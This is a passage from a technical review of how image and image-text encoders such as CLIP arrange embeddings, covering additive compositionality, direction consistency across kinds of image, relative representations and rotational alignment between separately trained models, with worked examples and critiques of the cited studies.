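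### Three arrangements of four images

A hypothetical encoder produces two numbers per image. It places an image of a blue circle at (1, 1), a red circle at (4, 2) and a blue square at (2, 4). The table gives three possible positions for a red square.

| Arrangement | Red square | Blue to red, circles | Blue to red, squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | (5, 5) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Trapezium | (8, 6) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
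| Irregular | (3, 7) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

A probe tests for linear separability, which holds in every row. A vertical line at 2.5 divides blue from red, and a horizontal line at 3 divides circles from squares.

The two colour changes point in the same direction in the parallelogram and the trapezium, since (6, 2) is twice (3, 1). In the irregular arrangement, their directions are 53 degrees apart.

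Additive decomposition holds only in the parallelogram. Each of its four embeddings is exactly their average, (3, 3), plus one vector for colour and one for shape. The colour vector is (1.5, 0.5) for red and (−1.5, −0.5) for blue, and the shape vector is (0.5, 1.5) for a square and (−0.5, −1.5) for a circle. No such vectors exist for the trapezium, because going from circle to square adds (1, 3) in blue and (4, 4) in red.

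The trapezium thus has a shared direction for colour but not for shape. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove that if colour and shape each have a shared direction, the four points either form a parallelogram or all lie on one line. So if the weaker version of the displacement claim holds exactly for every property, the stronger version also holds. Real embeddings satisfy neither version exactly, so researchers measure how close the embeddings come.

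### Adding up captions

Trager and colleagues began with CLIP's text embeddings because it is easy to change a single word in a caption. To find the vector for "red", they average the embeddings of all captions that contain "red" and subtract the average of all captions. They prove that vectors found this way give the closest additive approximation of the caption embeddings in squared distance.

They tested the approximation on MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with one of 115 adjectives and one of 245 nouns. CLIP would normally compare each photograph with the captions for all 28,175 combinations. Using only 360 vectors, one per word, raised accuracy at naming both the adjective and the noun from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT-Zappos, a set of shoe photographs with 192 combinations of material and type, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Embedding each word in its own caption, such as "image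 of a red object", did worse than the averages on both datasets, so the vector to add for "red" is evidently not the embedding of such a caption.

Classification can succeed even when the additive approximation is loose, so the size of the error matters too. The average squared distance between two MIT-States captions is 0.78. Replacing every embedding with the overall average would leave a mean squared error of half that, 0.39, while the additive approximation leaves 0.23. The approximation accounts for about 41% of the variance.

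For an untrained text encoder, the average squared distance is 0.10 and the error is 0.04. The untrained embeddings all lie close together, so the error is small even though the sums account for only about a fifth of the variance. This weakens Trager and colleagues' interpretation of the small error as a sign that embeddings are already compositional before training. The one-fifth figure is a rough estimate, because the published numbers are heavily rounded and the error reported for the untrained encoder on the shoe captions is larger than its definition allows.

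Some of the structure in an untrained encoder's embeddings comes from repeated words. "A photo of a red car" and "a photo of a red house" share most of their text, so even an encoder with random weights gives them similar embeddings. When Trager and colleagues plotted "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words, the regular arrangement appeared only with the trained encoder.

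CLIP's loss, in which a caption's probability is proportional to exp(cos/τ), gives a reason to expect caption embeddings to form parallelograms. Suppose that for every image, the odds of "red" against "blue" are the same in captions about squares as in captions about circles. The log odds are then also the same, so the difference between the embeddings of "red square" and "blue square" has the same dot product with every image embedding as the difference between those of "red circle" and "blue circle". If the image embeddings span the whole space, the two differences must be equal, and the four caption embeddings form a parallelogram. Trager and colleagues prove that the converse also holds.

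The condition fails where words affect each other's meaning. For a photograph of a glasshouse, the odds of "green" are much higher before "house" than before "bike". The sums matched idioms such as "cold shoulder" less closely. The condition also fails for a picture of a red square beside a blue circle, because the likelier colour depends on which shape is named. Exactly additive embeddings therefore cannot handle binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which object.

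Trager and colleagues also found that a difference between image embeddings was useful when added to a text embedding. The task was to find a photograph of one particular shirt from a description such as "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch". They took the embedding of the description, subtracted the average image embedding of shirts in general, and added the average embedding of five photographs of the particular shirt. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right photograph always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The description alone scored 17.6, adding the particular shirt without subtracting the general one scored 22.1, and the full method scored 37.0. The test set had only 221 images of 50 garments, but the large gain from the subtraction suggests that the difference between embeddings carries the useful information.

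### Photographs and the curved surface

Photographs are harder to study, because each one varies in many ways besides its labels and many combinations of labels are rare or missing. CLIP also rescales every embedding to length 1, which limits the parallelograms that four embeddings can form. Suppose the corners are z, z + a, z + b and z + a + b, where a is the colour change and b is the shape change. Because z and z + a both have length 1, 2z·a + ‖a‖² = 0. Because z + b and z + a + b also have length 1, 2(z + b)·a + ‖a‖² = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a·b = 0, so the parallelogram must be a rectangle.

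Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, avoid this restriction by flattening the sphere before they add anything. They find the point μ on the sphere with the smallest total squared angle to all the image embeddings, and draw a flat map centred on it, called the tangent space. An embedding u at an angle θ from μ goes to

v = θ (u − (u·μ)μ) / ‖u − (u·μ)μ‖

so its direction on the map is the direction in which one would leave μ to reach u, and its distance from the centre is the angle. The curvature is large enough to matter. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text*, CLIP's embeddings of MIT-States photographs lie 0.78 radians from the centre on average, or about 45 degrees.

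They then average the map positions of all training photographs with a given attribute or object, giving more weight to photographs that CLIP matches well with their captions. Adding the average for "sliced" to the average for "banana" and returning the sum to the sphere gives a predicted position for sliced bananas, even if the training photographs include none. The table compares these predictions with CLIP's ordinary caption-based classification.

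| Dataset | Method | Attribute | Object | Combinations unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | Captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| UT-Zappos | Sums of image averages | 36.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| MIT-States | Captions | 33.0% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| MIT-States | Sums of image averages | 28.1% | 45.3% | 36.1% |

The sums did better than captions on shoes and worse on the more varied photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the sums, because the averages come from labelled photographs in the same dataset and the captions use no labels. Giving every photograph equal weight made little difference, so the result hardly depends on the captions used for weighting.

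The averages also include whatever tends to appear with an object. When Berasi and colleagues used an image generator to turn the sums into pictures, the vector for "boat" also produced water, and "tiger" plus "horse" produced something close to a zebra.

Recognising new combinations is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems. In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) compared each photograph separately with the attribute average and the object average, then added the two scores. This was enough to recognise unseen combinations without predicting their positions. In flat space, the method is nearly the same as comparing the photograph with the sum of the two averages, since the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Success requires only that a photograph of a sliced banana score highly with both averages, which can happen even if the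 embeddings form a trapezium rather than the parallelogram that additivity requires. Vaish and colleagues also found compositional structure in DINOv2, which is trained only on images, so training on captions is not essential for it.

A weaker requirement makes sense for properties that have an order, such as age. Sonthalia and colleagues cite their earlier result, from *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), that a linear map can recover many ordered attributes from popular vision encoders. This means that older faces, for example, lie further along some direction. Two faces may still move by different amounts along that direction as they age, and may move differently in other directions, so the finding is closer to separability than to a shared displacement.

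### When a shared displacement is necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that one ability, compositional generalization, does require the parallelogram. They start with a fixed encoder and a linear probe for each property. They train the probes on some combinations of properties and test them on all combinations, with three requirements.

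Divisibility requires the space to contain, for every combination, a point that the probes would classify correctly on all properties. Transferability requires probes trained on any permitted subset of the combinations to classify every combination correctly. Stability requires probes trained on different permitted subsets to give identical probabilities for every input.

The theorem concerns k properties with two values each, and one embedding for each of the 2ᵏ combinations. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or all sets containing one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single property. With colour and shape, either rule permits any three of the four images. If the requirements hold and training minimises the usual logistic loss by gradient descent, every embedding is a sum of one vector per property, and changes in different properties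 move the embedding in perpendicular directions.

An example with two attributes, colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle), shows how the proof works. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. We can scale the colour probe so that the nearest red training points score +1 and the nearest blue ones score −1. If training leaves out the red square, the red circle is the only red example, so it must score exactly +1. Likewise, if training leaves out the red circle, the red square must score +1. Stability makes the probe the same in both cases, so both red images score +1 whichever one is left out. By the same reasoning, both blue images score −1. Changing the shape therefore doesn't change the colour score.

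The widest margin also determines the probe's weights w, because the vector along the shortest line between the two classes is 2w/‖w‖². With the red square left out, this line runs from a point p between the blue circle and the blue square to the red circle. With the blue square left out, it runs from the blue circle to a point q between the red circle and the red square. Both lines have the same length and direction, so p + q equals the red circle plus the blue circle.

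The shape probe scores circles −1 and squares +1. The scores of the two circles add up to −2, so the scores of p and q must too. Neither can score below −1, so each scores exactly −1 and contains no share of a square. Hence p is the blue circle and q is the red circle, and the colour change for circles is 2w/‖w‖². The same argument for squares gives the same vector, so the four points form a parallelogram. A change of shape doesn't affect the colour score, so it must be perpendicular to w, and therefore to the colour change.

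If the colour and shape changes are not at right angles, a colour probe can misclassify an image left out of its training. In the earlier parallelogram, the colour change (3, 1) and shape change (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose a colour probe trains on every image except the red circle. The closest red and blue images are then the two squares, and the widest-margin boundary runs halfway between them, along 3x + y = 15. At the red circle, (4, 2), 3x + y is 14, so the probe classifies it as blue. If the four images formed a rectangle, the probe would classify the left-out image correctly, whichever one it was.

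Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse in this setting, so exact additivity with right angles is both necessary and sufficient for such probes. They describe perfect stability as an idealisation. The theorem also assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the probes are retrained, whereas real training produces one encoder from one dataset. It therefore identifies the arrangement that perfect generalisation would require, but doesn't explain why training CLIP or SimCLR should produce it.

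### How close trained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues measured how nearly encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families satisfy these conditions. They used datasets that vary each property systematically. In dSprites, for example, simple shapes differ in six properties, including size, colour and position. As with the captions, averaging all embeddings that share a value gives the vector for that value. The fit is

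R² = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where z is an embedding, ẑ is the sum of its vectors and z̄ is the average embedding. A score of 1 means perfect additivity, and 0 means the sums do no better than the average.

The R² scores cover only the part of the space that the probes use, so they leave out anything an embedding holds beyond the labelled properties. This part was rescaled so that a few directions of large variation could not dominate. The encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The ranges overlap because the baseline varies between datasets, but the encoders beat it on each one. Sums of separate vectors thus capture about half of the variation that matters for these properties, and some of that half would be captured by chance.

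The cosine similarity between directions for the same property averaged about 0.54, and between directions for different properties about 0.1, or 84 degrees. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the 0.1 alone is little evidence that training separated the properties. But in an untrained encoder, the similarity between directions for different properties was 0.32, so training does seem to have moved them apart.

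To test generalisation, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on every dataset, and the untrained encoder had the lowest R² and accuracy. The pattern held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

This link is a correlation across ready-made encoders. Better training could improve both the fit and the accuracy without either causing the other. The two measures also aren't fully independent, because the fit is computed only in the part of the space that the probes use. Changing the additivity of a single encoder and retesting it would give stronger evidence.

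### The same change in different kinds of image

The images in a dataset like dSprites are all of one kind. A stricter test compares different kinds, for example by checking whether changing the number shown from two to three moves the embedding of a photograph of fingers in the same direction as that of a handwritten digit. Sonthalia and colleagues ran this test on 46 encoders with ten changes, dividing the images for each change into kinds such as dots, fingers, digits and rendered spheres.

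The displacement claim compares images that differ in one property only, but no photograph of a clean kitchen has a dirty twin. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore take equal numbers of clean and dirty kitchens and pair them off so that the total distance between the paired embeddings is as small as possible. Each pair k gives a displacement Δₖ. The direction consistency within one kind of image is

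DC = (1/n) Σₖ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ)

where n is the number of pairs and v₋ₖ is the average of all the displacements except Δₖ. Leaving out Δₖ prevents a displacement from agreeing with itself. To compare two kinds, they take the average displacement of one, say kitchens, and compute its average cosine with the individual displacements of the other, say carpets. As a baseline, they replace the displacements under test with those between random pairs of images from the whole dataset, and they count a direction as detectable if its score is significantly higher.

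Directions were detectable in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within one kind of image and in 52.2% of 13,984 tests across kinds. The rate across kinds differed greatly between properties.

| Change | Detectable within one kind | Detectable across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
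| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over where the visual cue stays the same. A horse has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles mark age on both faces and hands, but three fingers look nothing like the digit 3. Sample size may also contribute, since the dog and horse sets had about 151 images per group and the sets for weather, dirt and wetness had 30. But sample size can't explain the whole pattern, because the results for weather, dirt and wetness differ widely even though their samples are the same size.

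The next table compares CLIP with a vision transformer trained on labels. Each change involves four kinds of image, which gives 12 comparisons across kinds. The scores across kinds include only the comparisons that scored above the baseline.

| Encoder | Change | DC within one kind | DC across kinds | Comparisons not above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | Two to three | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 | 8 of 12 |
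| CLIP | Two to three | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 0 of 12 |
| Trained on labels | Clean to dirty | 0.20–0.52 | 0.05 | 11 of 12 |
| CLIP | Clean to dirty | 0.35–0.62 | 0.09–0.25 | 1 of 12 |

The label-trained network has a separate direction for "one more" in each kind of image. CLIP's directions agree only slightly across kinds. For the change from two to three, CLIP's scores average about 0.66 within one kind and 0.19 across kinds. Noise in the individual displacements lowers both figures. If that noise is unrelated to either direction, dividing 0.19 by 0.66 gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the average directions of two kinds: 0.29, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Adding CLIP's "two to three" vector for fingers to the embedding of a handwritten 2 would therefore move it mostly in an irrelevant direction.

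Captions are a plausible source of the agreement that CLIP does have, since the word "three" can accompany images of fingers, spheres and digits. DINOv3, which is trained only on images, had no detectable agreement between digits and any other kind of image. But the encoders also differ in their training data, and agreement does not always require captions. For the change from clean to dirty, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored 0.57 and 0.61 between kitchens and rooms, well above CLIP.

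For all ten changes, encoders with more consistent directions within one kind also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds. Neither Sonthalia and colleagues nor Uselis and colleagues tested SimCLR. The theory of contrastive training predicts consistent displacements for SimCLR under ideal conditions, but the results for DINO and the masked autoencoder can't replace a measurement of SimCLR itself.

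### Pairs matched by distance

The matching step assumes that the dirty kitchen nearest to a clean one is its best available match, which is a form of the distance claim. But CLIP's distances often weight properties differently from how people do. If the distances mostly reflect lighting, the pairs will match in lighting but differ in layout. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are approximate.

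Matching can change the direction consistency but not the average displacement. Suppose two clean kitchens have embeddings (0, 0) and (10, 0), and two dirty ones have embeddings (1, 0) and (11, 0). Matching by distance gives two displacements of (1, 0) and a direction consistency of 1. The opposite pairing gives displacements of (11, 0) and (−9, 0) and a consistency of −1. The average displacement is (1, 0) in both cases, because it always equals the average dirty embedding minus the average clean one, however the kitchens are paired.

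Matching therefore doesn't change the estimated direction, but it does affect how consistent the individual displacements look. Because the average is fixed, making the displacements shorter also makes them cluster around it. If we split a single group of clean kitchens at random and matched the halves, the consistency would tend to be above zero even though there would be no change to detect. The baseline uses random pairs without matching, so it doesn't correct for this. A better control would shuffle the "clean" and "dirty" labels within each kind of image and then match the pairs as usual.

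The 99.1% is weak evidence for another reason. Random pairs point in all directions, so their average cosine is close to zero, and almost any difference between the average embeddings of clean and dirty kitchens will produce a higher one. Even the irregular arrangement of circles and squares, with colour changes 53 degrees apart, has a consistency of 0.6. A detectable direction within one kind of image may therefore reflect little more than a difference between two group averages.

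The results across kinds of image are more reliable. The direction comes from one kind and the displacements from another, so matching within each kind can make an existing agreement easier to detect but can't make unrelated directions agree. The agreement could still come from a shared side effect, for instance if photographs of dirty rooms and dirty kitchens both tend to be darker.

Sonthalia and colleagues also used each direction as a classifier. This needs only the average displacement, so it avoids the problem of matching. They took the clean-to-dirty direction from one kind of image and used it to sort images of another kind, locating the midpoint with five labelled examples per class. Accuracy tended to be higher for encoders whose directions agreed more across kinds of image, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the two-to-three direction, 0.66 for clean-to-dirty and 0.53 for foggy-to-sunny.

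## Comparisons between separately trained models

A direction that carries over between kinds of image, or a distance that follows a taxonomy, could be peculiar to one training run. If a second run of CLIP, started from different random weights, arranged the same images differently, these results would describe one network rather than the training method. Comparing the two runs' coordinates can't test this, because a rotation changes the coordinates but leaves every similarity between images the same.

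In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits several times from scratch. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. They allowed it only two numbers per image so that they could plot the result. The plots showed nearly the same pattern each time, but at a different angle.

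### Positions relative to anchors

Moschella and colleagues remove the arbitrary angle by describing each embedding through its similarities to a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. With anchors a₁ to a_m, the relative representation of an input x is the list

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_m))

where x and the a's stand for the embeddings. Suppose the dog and the truck from the earlier circle are the anchors, and a second training run places everything 50 degrees further round.

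| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (anchor) | 10° | 60° |
| Truck (anchor) | 100° | 150° |
| Cat | 30° | 80° |
| Cat's coordinates | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.17, 0.98) |
| Cat's cosines with dog and truck | (0.94, 0.34) | (0.94, 0.34) |

The cat photograph's coordinates in the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.64, but its relative representation is the same in both. Fixing the image's position takes as many independent anchors as the space has dimensions, as it does with texts in CLIP, and the anchors must be the same inputs in both models. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes this as a correspondence in the data, which avoids the need to match individual neurons between the models.

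Moschella and colleagues tried the method on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which other researchers had trained on different texts. They used 300 anchor words and compared about 20,000 words found in both sets. The average cosine between a word's two embeddings was 0.01 for the original coordinates and 0.86 for the relative representations. The 0.86 is hard to interpret alone, since two lists of mostly positive numbers have a high cosine whatever they describe. Nearest-neighbour rankings are better evidence. A word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the word itself, and the two sets shared roughly half of each word's ten nearest neighbours.

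A harder test is to connect parts of different networks without further training. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on relative representations from one image encoder, a vision transformer, and then tested it on those from other encoders. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Encoder supplying the images | CIFAR-100, 20 groups | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
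|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 91.9 | 78.9 |
| Smaller vision transformer | 84.3 | 48.3 |
| Transformer combined with a ResNet | 81.4 | 44.7 |
| ReXNet, a convolutional network | 76.8 | 30.8 |

With ordinary embeddings, the one foreign encoder whose output had the right number of coordinates scored 6.2 on the 20 broad groups and 0.07 on the 1,000 classes, about what guessing would give. Relative representations recover most of the performance on the 20 groups but much less on the 1,000 classes. The encoders, none of which was SimCLR or CLIP, are similar in which groups they place an image near, but differ more on fine distinctions.

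### One rotation for images and texts

If two CLIP-type models really differ only by a rotation, it should be possible to find that rotation and apply it. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues attempted this in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* with three pairs of models:

- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs
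- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP
- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and FLAVA, another image-text model

The same images were embedded with both models, and each model's mean embedding was subtracted. The columns of X are the centred embeddings from one model, and the columns of Y are those from the other. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖Y − QX‖². Since Q preserves lengths, only one term of the expanded square depends on Q, and the best Q maximises the trace of QᵀM, where M = YXᵀ. The singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with non-negative entries that act as stretch factors. The trace is then the sum of these factors, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. Those diagonal entries can't exceed 1, and they all equal 1 when Q = UVᵀ, so the solution is M with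 the stretch Σ removed.

The mapping raised the cosine between the two models' embeddings of the same pet photograph from near zero to about 0.8 to 0.9. Gupta and colleagues then applied the same Q to text embeddings, which they had not used to fit it, and the cosines between matching texts also rose sharply. This is surprising because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions (the modality gap), so a map could fit one region well and be wrong in the other.

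These cosines overstate the agreement. After rotating an embedding, Gupta and colleagues add the target model's average embedding, using separate averages for images and texts. Suppose two random pet photographs have an average cosine of 0.64 in the target model. A useless map that sent every photograph to the target's average would then have an average cosine of √0.64, or 0.8. In their own comparison, adding the averages raised the cosines significantly.

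Tests of whether the class is right depend much less on this step, and their results also support a shared rotation. When photographs were mapped into the target model, their neighbours were of the right breed about as often as those of the target's own photographs. A map fitted to pets also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of varied objects, once the averages had been recomputed. Mapping from one model to a third through a second gave almost the same results as mapping directly. Agreement was strongest between two OpenAI models of different designs that had probably been trained on the same data. Maps fitted to texts worked less well for images than maps fitted to images, perhaps because the datasets contain far fewer distinct texts.

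Fitting Q requires few examples. Gupta and colleagues fitted it on photographs of some of the 37 pet breeds and tested it on the rest. Performance stopped improving at about 10 to 15 breeds. An image search service could therefore change models by rotating its stored embeddings instead of embedding billions of pictures again.

They also tried an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network. Both aligned the two models' images more closely than the rotation did, but the texts they mapped were worse at classifying the target model's images. A further test, which maps both images and texts and then classifies one using the other, is less informative because a rotation preserves the source model's image-text cosines. Even a random rotation would do well, apart from the effect of the added averages. The paper's main text and appendix conflict on which kind of map gives the higher cosine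 between matching texts.

### Why texts should rotate with images

Gupta and colleagues prove that the shared rotation follows if the two models' cosines agree for enough image-text pairs. Let f(x) and g(y) be the first model's embeddings of image x and text y, let f̃(x) and g̃(y) be the second's, and suppose each embedding has d numbers.

The proof begins with d anchor texts, none of whose embeddings in the second model is a weighted sum of the others. Put the first model's embeddings of these texts in the rows of G and the second's in the rows of G̃. If both models give every image the same cosines with the anchor texts, then Gf(x) = G̃f̃(x), so

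f̃(x) = G̃⁻¹G f(x) = A f(x)

Each image has the same relative representation in both models when texts are the anchors, so a linear map A must relate the two sets of image embeddings.

A linear map can still change lengths and angles. For example, A might leave (1, 0) where it is and send (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). Both embeddings keep length 1, but the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 53 degrees. An image at (0.71, 0.71) rules out this A, because A would give it a length of 1.26 and CLIP-type embeddings always have length 1. In d dimensions, AᵀA has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and each image's length gives one equation in them. With enough varied images, the only solution is AᵀA = I, which means A is orthogonal.

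Q then determines the text embeddings too. For every image x, g̃(y) must have the same dot product with Qf(x) as g(y) has with f(x). Qg(y) satisfies this, and it is the only vector that does if the image embeddings span the space. The same reasoning suggests why flexible maps fitted to images transfer badly to texts. If A doubled the image embeddings along some direction, the text embeddings would have to be halved along it to keep the cosines the same, so applying A to the texts would be wrong.

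Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. For d = 512, the length argument needs at least 131,328 images, and no dataset in the experiments has half that many. A variant covers images that occupy fewer dimensions, but it determines only the part of each text embedding that lies in those dimensions. Another version of the theorem allows the cosines to differ by up to ε. Its bound on the distance from f̃(x) to the nearest linear prediction is at least √d·ε, or 22.6ε here. At ε = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1, the length of the embedding itself. The close fit between actual models is therefore mainly an experimental finding, and the theorem offers a reason for it.

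Gupta and colleagues give one reason why two models trained on different data might agree on image-text cosines. They prove that InfoNCE's ideal score, the log of the co-occurrence ratio, changes only by a constant if each dataset filters images and texts independently of each other. Removing blurred photographs or texts in other languages could satisfy this condition. LAION-400M doesn't satisfy it, because its creators used CLIP to select pairs whose image and text matched. This use of CLIP also means that the first pair of models was not fully independent.

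Gupta and colleagues report that image-text similarities agree much better across versions of CLIP than similarities within one modality do. Their evidence that single-modality similarities agree less well is unclear. The caption to their plot defines single-modality similarity as the dot product of an image embedding from one model with an image embedding from the other, which would change if either model's embeddings were rotated. If a single rotation mapped one model's image embeddings exactly onto the other's, the image-to-image cosines within the two models would be identical.

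### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts are the shadows in this comparison.

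"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares models mainly by the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many visual tasks resembled one another, while weak models differed both from these and from each other. The paper also compares vision models with language models by embedding pictures from Wikipedia in the former and their captions in the latter. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. CLIP shared more neighbours with language models than other vision models did, but this overlap fell after CLIP was trained further on ImageNet labels.

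Huh and colleagues suggest several causes: fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best arrangement, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also offer a proof for an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one image and one text, and each image or text comes from exactly one event. In that world, images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding texts do, so a contrastive learner that treats observations close together in time as matches would learn the same similarities from images as from texts.

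Huh and colleagues name SimCLR as an example of the kind of loss they have in mind. But how often two of SimCLR's altered copies match depends on the choice of alterations. Models trained with and without colour distortion therefore have different ideals, and would differ even if each reached its ideal perfectly. CLIP also departs from the idealised world, because thousands of different pictures can share the caption "a dog on a beach". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires images and texts to carry the same information, and they found that more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models.

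The agreement is also modest. The highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. With ten nearest neighbours chosen from 1,024 pairs, this means the two models shared fewer than two of the ten on average, although chance would give only about 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues later disputed what the trend means. They corrected the similarity scores for the scores that shuffled pairs would get. After the correction, the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA mostly disappeared. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a global arrangement.

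*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes part of this result to the correction. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting it, and the CKA of shuffled pairs is highest for layers that vary in many directions. If larger models have more such layers, the correction lowers their scores more. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. The correction did not reverse the trend when the layers were chosen in advance. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging globally.

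Measured agreement also depends on the number of images. In the same work, Shi, Han and colleagues measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models, and the median fell from 9.1% with 256 images to 0.85% with 16,384. An image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in the larger set, so that set tests finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance falls even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the models still share many more close neighbours than unrelated models would, though few overall.

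### How much depends on the objective

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement between models depends on the images used to measure it. They computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers and medical images. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that if models A and B are more alike than A and C on flowers, they tend to be more alike on medical images too.

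The average correlation was 0.756. Image-text models resembled one another most. Self-supervised models, the category that includes SimCLR, resembled one another less, but their similarities to other models changed least between datasets. The training objective affected similarity more than architecture or network size did, but its effect was hard to separate from that of the training data, because only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets and none of them had trained on ImageNet.

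These results also weaken the claim that better models converge on similar embeddings. Pairs of models with similar accuracy tended to have similar embeddings on flowers and other narrow subjects, but many pairs that classified ImageNet well arranged its images quite differently. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic hypothesis holds for only some datasets.

Theory can predict how a change of objective should affect the arrangement. SigLIP's loss has the same ideal score as InfoNCE, up to a constant, which fits its close match with CLIP after a rotation. The spectral contrastive loss, which penalises the squared similarity of non-matches, leads to the co-occurrence ratio itself instead of its log. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with finitely many inputs, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

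2(1 − exp(−D/(2t)))

under the spectral loss, where t is the temperature. Take the dog, the cat and the truck with t = 0.5. Their squared distances of 0.12, 1.32 and 2 become 0.23, 1.46 and 1.73. The order is the same and every image keeps its nearest neighbour, but the largest squared distance is now 8 times the smallest instead of 17 times. No rotation could produce that change.

In simulations of the simplified model, the two kinds of learner came to put distances in the same order, but only with a great deal of data. For eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs had the same complete order with 268 million examples, and 94 did with 17 billion.

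Shi and colleagues had recorded their predictions in advance, and this one failed for real networks. They trained networks with each loss on 500,000 images resembling those in CIFAR-10. In all 64 pairs of an InfoNCE network and a spectral one, even the nearest neighbours differed by more than the limit set beforehand. In theory, an increasing function should convert one network's distances into the other's, but the best such function removed only 15% of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit. So two contrastive losses that should rank distances identically can produce different neighbours in practice, and the close match between CLIP-type models can't be assumed for contrastive models in general.

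SimCLR's h can also vary between runs because the layer after it can undo a stretch. Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, which has the same freedom. Without a penalty on large weights, each run kept a stretch that came from its random starting weights, and none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours within the set limits, however much data they had. With a penalty, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. In larger networks with a linear final layer, however, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours at 250,000 images even without the penalty, again contrary to the prediction. Starting weights can therefore have a lasting effect on distances without necessarily changing which examples are neighbours. Testing whether they do so in SimCLR would require comparing several SimCLR runs directly.

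### Reproducible is not the same as correct

When two separately trained models agree after a rotation, the arrangement must come from something they share, such as their data, their objective or a common bias of their architectures, and not from an accident of one set of starting weights. This agreement supports the rotation claim well, at least for CLIP-type models, but only weakly supports the claim that nearby images are alike. Two programs that write out an image's pixels give identical distances, yet those distances are a poor guide to what people find similar.

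Separately trained models can also fail to capture the same property. Captions rarely mention the exact hue of a rock, and distances in the CLIP-type model that Sanders and colleagues tested hardly reflected it. A second model trained on similar captions may well fail to capture hue too. Distances in the two models would then match each other closely but differ from people's similarity judgments.

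*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from philosophy, the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs with two kinds of thing, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents one of them or "one or the other". The property in VGG-16 that was high for many animals and also for cages is an example. Finding the same property in ten more networks would show that it is reproducible, but not whether it represents animals or animals and the places where people photograph them. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

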